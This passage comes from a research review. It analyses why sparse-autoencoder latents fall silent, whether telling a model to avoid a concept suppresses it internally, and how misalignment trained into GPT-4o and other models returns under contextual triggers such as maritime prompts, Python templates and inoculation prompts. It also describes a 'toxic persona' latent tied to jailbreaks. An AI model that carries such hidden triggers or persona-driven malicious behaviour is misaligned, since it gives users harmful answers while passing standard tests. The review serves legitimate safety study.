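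This makes it hard to interpret a list of latents that fell silent under an instruction. Many of them might have fallen silent after any extra words. To attribute the silence to the instruction, the researcher has to compare it with a harmless instruction of the same length and form, and show that the original instruction silences knife latents clearly more often.

Bolik and colleagues then checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. They took the autoencoder from the layer where a latent was missing and ran it on the residual stream of every earlier layer. In Gemma 3 270M, the share of lost latents that had been active earlier was low in the first layers, reached about 60% in the middle and then fell. For the Gemma models and GPT-2 Small, the share typically peaked between 50% and 80%. It stayed near 40% in Llama and reached about 80% in Mistral, though only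 a few Mistral layers had autoencoders. In most of the Gemma autoencoders, these latents had already fired on the noun itself, not just elsewhere in the phrase.

If a latent fires on "shovel" at layer 6 but not at layer 10, the components between those layers are the ones to examine for a possible suppressor. Finding no activation at layer 6 is less informative, because the autoencoder learned its directions from layer 10 and may miss the same feature at layer 6 if the model represents it in a slightly different direction there.

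Bolik and colleagues' split of the lost latents' pre-activations, p, depends on a cut-off θ:

near zero: −θ ≤ p ≤ θ  
negative: p < −θ

For JumpReLU autoencoders, θ is the latent's own threshold. For the others, θ was set to 0.1. In Gemma 3 270M, the lost latents that had been active earlier were mostly near zero on the noun, but 10–20% were typically negative across the whole phrase. Lost latents with no earlier activity followed no simple pattern, and few stayed near zero or stayed negative through all the earlier layers.

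Mistral and GPT-2 were exceptions. Among lost latents that had been active earlier, almost all were negative in Mistral, while few were negative or near zero in GPT-2. The autoencoders may explain both results. Mistral's use a plain ReLU, so a lost latent has a pre-activation of zero or less, and anything below −0.1 counts as negative. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 counts as near zero down to −2, so a pre-activation of −0.5 would be near zero for that latent but negative in Mistral. GPT-2's autoencoders are TopK, so a lost latent can have a pre-activation well above 0.1 and belong to neither group.

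Bolik and colleagues also tested whether interference causes the losses. They added random mixtures of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the noun's activation, scaling each mixture to the activation's length. In the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive coefficients produced losses comparable to the real ones in some early and middle layers. But these losses did not grow with depth as the real ones did, and the results in the other models were quite different. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause.

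They also doubt that feature absorption explains most of the losses. The Gemma 3 autoencoders lost latents in much the same way as the others, even though they are of the Matryoshka type, which trains at several nested sizes at once and reduces absorption. That comparison is fairly weak, because the other autoencoders were trained on other models. What silences most of these latents is still unknown.

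### Why a TopK autoencoder has to drop latents

A TopK autoencoder always keeps k latents, so it must drop an old one whenever a new one enters, as Bolik and colleagues point out. Suppose k is 3, and the highest pre-activations on "shovel" are 5 for tools, 4 for metal and 3 for gardens. Adding "yellow" brings in two new latents at 6 and 4.5. The top three values are now 6, 5 and 4.5, so the autoencoder sets the latents for metal and gardens to zero. The lost-latent rate is 2/3, even though the pre-activations of those two latents have not changed.

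Competition between latents can also imitate reactivation. If the next prompt drops the word "yellow", the metal latent returns, although nothing was suppressing it and nothing in the new prompt suggests metal. To check for this, the researcher records the latent's pre-activation and the cut-off, which is the lowest value in the top k, in both contexts. If the pre-activation stayed the same and the cut-off moved, competition from other latents explains the change.

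The conventional autoencoders in Wang and colleagues' comparison use a variant called BatchTopK, which shares the budget across a batch of inputs. With a budget of 128 per input and ten inputs, it keeps the 1,280 largest activations in the batch, however they are distributed among the inputs. Whether a knife latent fires on one prompt can therefore depend on which other prompts are in the batch, unless a fixed threshold replaces the shared budget during testing.

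### When another latent has absorbed the feature

In feature absorption, a latent's activation is zero even though the model is still using the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) treats this as a special case of low sensitivity, where a latent fails to fire on text it seems to be about. The "starts with S" latent that stays silent on "short" is otherwise a decent detector, so a researcher who looked at a handful of examples would probably trust it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S words it catches with the share of its firings that are correct, is 0.81.

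Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty. Separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" would both have to fire on "short". If the "short" latent's decoder direction also contains some of the "starts with S" direction, that latent alone can reconstruct the input just as well. They reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder learned one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently. But when feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 contained both features' directions.

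In the real autoencoder, the "short" latent is about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent is. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream.

Suppose a "cleaver" latent has absorbed the knife feature. The knife latent is zero on "the cook put down the cleaver" but fires when the next prompt contains "blade". A researcher could report that the new context had reactivated a suppressed feature, when the model had represented knives in both prompts. Absorption can also hide a real reactivation if a cue brings the feature back through the "cleaver" latent while the researcher measures only the knife latent.

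Chanin and colleagues' method for detecting absorption would also work here. The researcher trains a probe for knives on the model's activations and looks for tokens where the probe detects knives but the knife latent is silent. At those tokens, the researcher repeats the two ablations that exposed the "short" latent, one before and one after removing the probe's direction, to test whether another latent is carrying the knife feature.

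They also defined an absorption rate:

absorption rate = (tokens with absorption) / (tokens the probe classifies correctly)

A token counts as a case of absorption if all the main first-letter latents are silent, the latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and that effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest. The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also cannot detect absorption after layer 17, because ablation at the word has little effect there.

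Wider and sparser autoencoders had more absorption. Sparser ones also tended to have first-letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while latents in denser ones caught more of the words but fired wrongly more often. A very sparse autoencoder is therefore a risky choice for studying silent features.

Newer training methods can reduce absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the usual co-occurrence of words during training and reports consistently less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) reports that encouraging the autoencoder to choose latents consistently across samples significantly reduces absorption. Neither paper reports eliminating it, so the probe is still worth training.

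### When the autoencoder has no latent for the concept

A wide autoencoder can learn separate latents for specific cases of a concept but none for the concept itself. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, although the model may use the general category. Similarly, an autoencoder might have one latent for kitchen knives and another for daggers, but none for knives in general. The kitchen-knife latent would go silent when a story moved from the kitchen to a castle, and become active again when the characters started cooking. This would look like suppression followed by reactivation, but the model might have represented a knife throughout.

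Chanin and colleagues detected splitting by training a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, the second latent clearly improved the probe for words starting with L, because one latent covered the capital letter and the other covered the lower-case one. A researcher who finds a split should track all the latents involved and call the feature silent only when all of them are silent.

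If a probe on the autoencoder's latents never comes close to matching one trained on the model's own activations, however many latents are added, the autoencoder may not have captured the concept. The latents would then be zero both before and after the cue, and the researcher might wrongly report that the cue had failed to reactivate the feature. The researcher can instead patch along the direction of the probe trained on the model's activations.

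Autoencoders are probably less likely to have a reliable latent for an abstract concept, such as deception, than for a concrete one, such as knives. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from a conventional autoencoder for Qwen3.5-9B-Base and counted those that tracked a stable concept that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% qualified, and a latent for deception would have to be among them. The share was 34.8% for the autoencoder trained on averaged spans.

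### A latent that needed the word "Despite"

A latent can also seem dead because the test inputs are too short. The system built by Liu and colleagues often starts by giving the model one vocabulary token at a time, preceded only by the start-of-text marker. One latent in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B stayed at zero for all 255,994 tokens. The system then put "Despite" in front of a random 50,000 of them, and four activated the latent. With the full vocabulary, 39 did. The strongest activation was 9.75, for "Despite soundness", followed by 9.06 for "Despite flawless".

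Most latents did not need this extra step. In the experiment with 100 latents, the system ran follow-up scans for only five. A collection of ordinary text can also have gaps. For another latent in the same layer, the 45 stored examples consisted mostly of the word "the". The single-token scan found 22 activating tokens that did not appear in those examples, including the Italian "Nel" and "Nella" (both "in the").

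There is no evidence that anything was suppressing the latent when "soundness" stood alone, so the result does not show that "Despite" reactivated a suppressed feature. The latent may respond to a good quality that the sentence is about to discount, which a single token cannot express. If so, the latent was silent in the scan because the model never received the input that the latent represents. Liu and colleagues treat the meaning of the pattern as a hypothesis.

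Repeating the scan with other opening words would be a useful control. If "Because" and "Besides" also activate the latent, it probably just needs a preceding word. If only "Despite" and "Although" activate it, contrast is part of what it represents. Testing for suppression would require comparing the upstream components' contributions to the latent with and without "Despite". Suppression is plausible if some component contributes negatively on "soundness" alone and "Despite" removes that contribution. If "Despite" only adds a positive contribution, the latent was silent because it lacked input.

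## Does telling a model to avoid a concept silence it inside?

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to tell the model not to mention it, but the instruction usually names the concept, which may be enough to activate it. Similarly, in 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues reported that telling people not to think of a white bear could make them think of it more often. Wegner's explanation, ironic process theory, is that suppressing a thought requires a process that keeps checking for it, which keeps the thought accessible. The return of the thought is known as ironic rebound.

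Some researchers think the same happens in language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that a model told not to reveal an answer probably keeps a representation of the answer to check each new token against. This is an interpretation of the model's behavior, not a measurement of its activations.

The weak version of the claim is that forbidding a concept makes it more active than not mentioning it, and the strong version is that forbidding it makes it more active than mentioning it without forbidding it. Only the strong version would show that the prohibition itself adds activation, because almost any prompt containing "knife" should activate the concept of a knife more than a prompt without the word.

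### What probes find after "do not mention"

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested both versions in Llama-3.1-8B, with 17 categories of concept and 136 short writing tasks. Each task came in five versions. For the task "Describe an arctic environment", they were:

| Condition | Added instruction |
|---|---|
| Absent | none |
| Mention | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Direct suppression | "Do not mention white bear." |
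| Indirect suppression | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated suppression | "Do not mention flowers." |

They trained a probe for each concept at every layer and applied it to the activations from these prompts, leaving out suppression runs in which the model named the concept anyway. Their main measure is

rise = (probe score under suppression) − (probe score with the concept absent)

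A probe reads one vector, but a prompt has many tokens. The researchers therefore tried the average over the tokens associated with the concept, the average over all tokens, and the last token alone. These are the results at the layer where each rise was largest:

| Tokens used | Layer | Absent | Suppressed | Mentioned | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 0.810 |
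| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.278 |

The weak version clearly holds, but much of the rise seems to come from the word itself. On the concept tokens, the probe scored 0.802 at layer 0 under both suppression and mention, against 0.219 with the concept absent. Layer 0 is presumably the input embeddings, since the researchers count 33 layers in a model that has 32. There, "white bear" has the same vectors whether the prompt asks for it or forbids it. So the score had risen by 0.583 before the model processed the instruction.

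Each row of the table shows the layer where suppression stood out most from the absent condition. This favours layers with unusually high suppression scores, so the table is poor support for the strong version, even though suppression scores higher than mention in every row. On the concept tokens, suppression was ahead by only 0.010 at layer 4, and mention was ahead by 0.02 to 0.07 at every layer listed from 8 onwards. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that scores are usually highest when the concept is mentioned, lower when it is suppressed, and lowest when it is absent, and that they did not find a general white-bear effect in the strong sense.

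The last-token result is the largest exception, with suppression 0.3 higher than mention. Word order may explain it. The concept comes last in "Do not mention white bear" but not in "Include white bear in the description", and an early layer might pass on information mainly from nearby tokens. Moving the concept to the end of both instructions would test this.

### When the prompt describes the concept without naming it

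Indirect suppression avoids the name, so it is a better test of whether the probe responds to more than the word. In Llama, the largest rise reported was 0.529, at layer 32. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated this test in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. These are the average probe scores across layers:

| Model | Absent | Described and forbidden | Named and requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
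| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

The order is the same in all three models, so the probes were not just recognising the concept's name. But the prompt in the middle column describes the concept and forbids it, while the prompt in the last column names it and asks for it. The lower score in the middle column could come from the description, the prohibition or both. A sixth condition, "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions", would separate the two effects.

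Individual words also explain part of the result. In Mistral, the largest rise was at layer 0, before any attention head could combine "large", "white" and "mammal" into the concept of a bear, so the probe must have been picking up associated vocabulary there. A description this close to a definition is also a much stronger hint than most contextual cues, so the result is weak evidence of whether "the chef diced the onions" would activate the concept of knives.

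### Signs that the model uses the concept

Since a probe score doesn't show that the model uses the concept, Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured the model's attention to tokens associated with it. On average, attention was slightly lower under suppression than under mention. The difference between suppression and unrelated suppression was 0.0009, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.55). That comparison had seven pairs of prompts, presumably because "Do not mention flowers" rarely gives the model any bear-related tokens to attend to, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

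Five individual heads attended more to the concept under direct suppression than under unrelated suppression. The largest difference was 0.053, for head 4 in layer 14. Their p-values ranged from 0.004 to 0.016, which is weak evidence in a model with about 1,000 heads. If these values were not corrected for the number of tests, around 16 heads would reach 0.016 or lower by chance. Three of the five were also among the ten heads with the largest increases over plain mention, so they are better candidates for a real effect. Even for these heads, attention to a token doesn't show how the head affects the output.

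The model's text gives more direct evidence, but the effect is small. The outputs' similarity to the forbidden concept averaged 0.285 under direct suppression, 0.273 with the concept absent, and 0.395 when the prompt asked for it. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret the 0.012 difference between the first two averages as the concept leaking into the text. For example, when they forbade any mention of self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead.

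The unrelated control makes this interpretation doubtful. Outputs under unrelated suppression scored 0.297, so the model's text was closer to white bears when it was told to avoid flowers than when it was told to avoid white bears. The small rise over the absent condition may come from adding any prohibition. About 12% of the control outputs named the target, which would have raised their similarity, but 10% of the outputs in the absent condition named it too.

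The instruction may also have been less successful than reported. Neither direct nor indirect suppression produced any explicit mentions of the concept. But the other conditions have 408 outputs each, while direct suppression has 375 and indirect suppression 380. If the missing outputs are the ones the researchers excluded for naming the concept, the counts are zero because of that exclusion. Direct suppression would then have failed about 8% of the time, only slightly less than the 10% rate of mentions with no instruction.

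### Does forbidding a word make it more likely?

By contrast, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that models become more likely to produce X after being told "do not mention X". Each of their 5,000 prompts introduces a topic, forbids a word and then continues with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text is about the topic (semantic), grammatical filler with little meaning (syntactic) or a restatement of the surrounding content (repetition). One prompt asks for text about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep" and then adds that people raise cows and pigs for food.

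The team then measured how likely the forbidden word was as the next token, in nine open models from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They define rebound as

rebound(ℓ) = log₂ p(word at length ℓ) − average log₂ p(word at the longest lengths)

where ℓ ranks the distractor's length from 0 to 1 and "longest" means the top 5%. Each extra bit doubles the probability. Eight of the nine models showed a clear rebound soon after the instruction, while GPT-OSS-20B showed little or even a negative one.

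Mann and colleagues use a word's probability after a very long distractor as the baseline, reasoning that the instruction has faded by then and the word's natural probability remains. But the mention of the word has faded too, and models tend to give recently used words a higher probability. Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1/100 just after the prohibition and 1/1,600 after a long distractor, which is a rebound of 4 bits. If a harmless sentence about sheep replaces the prohibition and the probability falls from 1/50 to 1/1,600, the "rebound" is 5 bits, even though nothing was forbidden. In this example, the prohibition made the word less likely than a plain mention did, yet the measure still counts the result as ironic rebound.

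The effect fades quickly, which fits this explanation. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type, rebound had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the length scale. Rebound must average zero at the longest distractors under Mann and colleagues' definition, although they write in their abstract that it intensifies with longer distractors.

They also define a second score, which removes the problem of distance by comparing the forbidding prompt with a neutral prompt of the same length, but the results they describe use the first score. The neutral prompt also omits the instruction containing the word, so the second score could only test the weak version of the claim. Testing the strong version requires a prompt that mentions sheep at the same distance without forbidding them.

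A sentence about cows and pigs is a contextual cue for sheep. Mann and colleagues report that such semantic distractors caused the strongest rebound, which would suggest that indirect cues can undo an instruction. But when rebound is added up over all lengths, semantic text came first in only five of the nine models. Text about farm animals also makes "sheep" more likely even without a prohibition. To show that it weakens the prohibition, the researchers would have to measure its effect with and without the prohibition and find a larger effect with it.

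Disabling the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time showed that 15 to 20 of its more than 1,000 heads, mostly in the middle layers, typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Single heads changed the forbidden word's logit by up to 4. The heads that suppressed the word most strongly were around layers 8 to 13, and those that amplified it most strongly were around layers 12 to 17.

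These ablations are better evidence than attention patterns because they show an effect on the output, but they don't show that the heads respond to the prohibition. A head that copies recent words would promote "sheep" after any sentence about sheep, so the same ablations are also needed on prompts that mention sheep without prohibiting the word. The backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe also make it risky to add up the effects of single heads.

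### Do the two studies disagree?

Telling a model to avoid a concept does not necessarily silence it inside, because the concept can be easy to read from the activations while later layers make the word less likely. Ramnauth and Scassellati compare different prompts and measure how well a probe can read the concept from the activations. Mann and colleagues instead compare the same kind of prompt at different distances and measure the probability of the next word.

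Both sets of results would follow if naming a concept activates it and forbidding it removes only part of that activation. The probe would then score highest when the prompt mentions the concept, lower when it forbids the concept and lowest when it leaves the concept out. The word would also be more likely just after the instruction than 1,000 tokens later. Neither study gives good evidence that forbidding a concept generally activates it more than mentioning it does.

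### Thinking about aquariums

Both studies have trouble separating the effect of the instruction from the effect of its words. An experiment that the AI company Anthropic first published in 2025 partly avoids this problem by measuring the concept later, while the model writes about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine Claude models to write out a given sentence. He told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. He then compared the activations on the written sentence with a direction for that word. The sentence was the same under both instructions, so its wording could not explain a difference.

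The direction was more active under "think" than under "don't think" in every model. In most models, its activity under "don't think" was still above the baseline, which was the average reading for unrelated words. Activity under the two instructions usually started to differ in the second half of the network.

Lindsey also checked whether any positive or negative statement would have the same effect. Replacing the instruction with "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. So the models were responding to whether the prompt encouraged them to think about the word, and not just to a negation like "don't".

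In recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the concept's activation fell back to baseline by the final layer, while in the older Claude 3 models it was still above baseline there. The recent models therefore look more like a case where later layers keep an active feature out of the text. But the fading alone doesn't show that anything is suppressing the activation.

Another, simpler explanation for the difference between the instructions is that the model is preparing to say the word. Lindsey raises this about *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), in which Li, Xiong and colleagues showed models labelled examples and then had them shift their own activations along a chosen direction. Their prompts implied that the model should write text like the examples, so the shift may have been a by-product of planning that text. Lindsey told his models to write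 nothing except the sentence, but he accepts that his experiment has a similar weakness.

### The missing comparison with plain mention

Lindsey's main experiment still didn't show whether "don't think about aquariums" activates the concept more than simply mentioning aquariums. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2026, makes that comparison. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. Leaving out a normalisation step, the scores are

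scores = W · J · h

where h is the activation, J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final layer, measured over 1,000 samples of text, and W converts the final layer into one score per word.

The model again copied an unrelated sentence. Each prompt either told it to concentrate on a concept, told it not to think about the concept, called the concept irrelevant, or just mentioned it. The researchers wrote five to eight versions of each type of prompt and counted the trials in which the concept became the lens's top word at any layer, on any copied token. They tested three Claude models, and the concept was either a sum or a category such as citrus fruits.

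The concept came out on top in almost no trials when the prompt didn't mention it, and in most trials when the prompt simply mentioned it. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised the rate only a little further. "Do not think about" gave roughly the same rate as a plain mention, while calling the concept irrelevant gave a clearly lower rate in every model. A third task, silently counting the characters in a line, did not follow this pattern, perhaps because it was harder for the models.

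This is good evidence against the strong version in these models. It also suggests that calling a concept irrelevant may make it less active than forbidding it would. However, a trial counts in full even if the concept comes top only once, so a prohibition could make the concept weaker or briefer without changing the rate. The result is therefore compatible with Lindsey's finding that activation is lower under "don't think" than under "think". Both studies come from the same company and use its own models, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

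A related test in the same study looked for signs of monitoring. The model copied a sentence under instructions to think or not to think about one of 40 concepts. Under "don't think", words beginning with "fail" appeared among the lens's top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared under "think". In the base model, before its training as an assistant, the rates under "don't think" were 17% and 30%. The words might mean that the model registered its failure to suppress the thought. The researchers are cautious about this interpretation because the words could also be a reaction to the instruction itself.

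### What an active forbidden concept may be for

Ramnauth and Scassellati say that their results are correlational, and that the forbidden concept might help the model follow the instruction or merely accompany it.

An ablation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some evidence that it helps. The prompts implied a concept without naming it. For example, one sentence implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model was then told to name either that country or a different one. The researchers selected 63 items on which the model could do both, and removed the implied concept's lens direction at one of two depths.

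Removing the direction for France late in the network, between about 75% and 92% of the way through, made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it earlier, between 38% and 54%, hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model fail about five times as often when the task was to avoid France. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind, such as a different country, had a much smaller effect.

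So the model seems to use its early representation of France to avoid saying "France". If that is also true of longer texts, an active knife feature after "do not mention knives" would not mean that the instruction had failed. Deleting the feature could then make the model more likely to mention a knife. The experiment tested only short answers, on items that the model already got right, and it removed a lens direction instead of an autoencoder latent. Unlike the other experiments in this area, it combined indirect cues that activated the concept with an ablation that tested whether the model was using it.

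## Do features suppressed by training return when the context hints at them?

An instruction suppresses a concept for one prompt, whereas training changes the model's weights and so affects every prompt. Developers use training to remove unwanted behavior, such as harmful behavior, that a model has learned. If the retrained model does well on standard questions, the behavior may be gone, or it may still appear in contexts that the questions don't cover.

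### Poisoned fish recipes

The most detailed evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment. Researchers further train, or fine-tune, a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws. The model then also gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. After each remedy, models could look aligned on standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the bad training data. The team calls this conditional misalignment.

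In the first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. The dangerous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The team then asked eight open-ended questions, each in a plain and a maritime version. Here are three of the pairs for GPT-4o with 20% dangerous recipes:

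| Topic | Plain version | Misaligned | Maritime version | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | no industry given | 0% | in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical dinner guests | a dinner party | 0% | a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored | on a road trip | 0% | on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The maritime versions mention the sea or fish but not poison or malice, so they can only bring back the bad behaviour by association. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because without maritime context the model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness.

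The rates are low, though. The team sampled 100 answers per question, so if the 1.4% comes from a single model, it is only one or two answers. The controls could also be tighter. The question about a road trip is a good control for the one about a fishing trip, but most of the plain questions just leave out the extra words, and perhaps any added setting would have had some effect. Asking how to make a quick buck in the hotel industry would test this.

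The difference between plain and maritime questions was also less clear in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to plain questions at any mixture, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several plain questions when the mixture contained only 10% dangerous recipes. Such answers became more common as that percentage increased.

### Insecure code behind a Python template

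The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues asked the eight standard questions with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

Without the system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. These are the rates with it:

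| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, which suggests that the odd format alone does not explain the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers. Other coding contexts also raised the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers. A note that the user was a Python programmer raised it, though by less than a code template did. A template for something other than code, such as a weather report, would have been a closer control.

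The best-controlled comparison uses models trained to write insecure code for users who wanted it for teaching. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the standard questions a similar classroom framing, these GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing, so the framing alone does not explain the result. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

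Training on harmless data afterwards left a much smaller effect. The team took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of their answers were still misaligned, which the team reports as ten times the rate without the prompt. Three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions give 2,400 answers, so this is about ten misaligned answers with the prompt and about one without it. The misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions.

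### When more bad data produced fewer bad answers

The average rate under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but some questions departed from this pattern. On some, misaligned answers appeared abruptly past a certain share. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share and then became less common. To check whether this was noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

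An abrupt rise could mean that training gradually pushed some internal feature over a threshold, but it could also result from the scoring. In the usual protocol, a judge model rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and only coherent answers below 30 count as misaligned. If a question's answers all drifted from 35 to 25, the measured rate would jump from 0% to 100%.

Neither explanation accounts for the later fall, since pushing a feature further past a threshold should keep it there. Perhaps models trained mostly on code answer with code more often, and those answers may not count as misaligned. Each point on these curves is a different set of models with the same cue, so the curves can't show how one model responds as a cue becomes stronger.

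These results are about outputs, so they don't show which internal feature returned, or whether one did. A prompt about a fishing trip might activate a general malicious persona, or the model might have separately learned to give harmful advice in response to anything about fish.

### Prompts with the opposite meaning

The third remedy includes inoculation prompting. During training, developers add a system prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when the prompt is absent. In one experiment, a small part of the training data paired personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When a question used that format, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers.

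Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training prompt. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates of this claim, despite its opposite meaning. Results varied greatly between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers.

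These triggers seem to depend more on shared words than on meaning. But with a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases worked, some of which shared few words with it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to tie misaligned behaviour to an invented token. English synonyms for the token, or a prompt that negated the instruction, often still produced the behaviour, though its strength varied widely between training runs. A study of reactivation by context therefore needs to test prompts with the opposite meaning as well as near-misses.

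### The toxic persona latent

Before the work on conditional misalignment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the features behind emergent misalignment (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents at GPT-4o's middle layer to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

They first measured every latent on 44 test questions and kept 1,000 candidates whose average activation had risen after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate to see which ones made it misaligned, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Adding the ten latents they ended up with to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

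Latent 10 was the strongest. In ordinary text, it fires mostly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it made GPT-4o sound like a comic villain, and the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Among the models the team examined, the rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones. Several of the other latents concerned sarcasm.

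Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens them, because a malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice. As a result, the model also adopts the character's other habits.

Two later studies fit this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmful data and found that similar kinds of latents became more active in all of them, including latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona before any fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, so any difference in the activations came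 from the described speaker. He extracted four directions from these differences in each of four subject areas, and the four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would.

Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout a fine-tune that normally causes misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But blocking the persona also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the drop to zero may partly reflect how little it learned. These results also all come from one model.

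He also tried to remove the misalignment from fine-tuned models by editing their weights. Three different edits failed to eliminate it, and in the clearest case about 97% of the persona component re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared. Such an edit can suppress a feature without removing the model's ability to produce it.

### An active latent and a clean test score

Wang and colleagues' most useful result on reactivation comes from mixing good and bad training data. Latent 10 rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. In their tests, misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

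Dubiński and colleagues, by contrast, report that models trained on 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when the questions came with the Python template. One explanation for both results is that a little bad data raises the persona latent on every question, but not enough to change the answer, and the coding context raises it further. Neither team measured latent 10 with and without the template, so this is a guess, and the template might work through a different latent.

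Wang and colleagues also found that a small amount of good data seems to reverse emergent misalignment. Retraining a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment almost to zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model retrained on it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The team suggests that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the broader misalignment without undoing what the model originally learned. If so, a coding cue could bring back what was suppressed, as in the later experiment with 10,000 conversations.

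### Measuring the persona with and without its trigger

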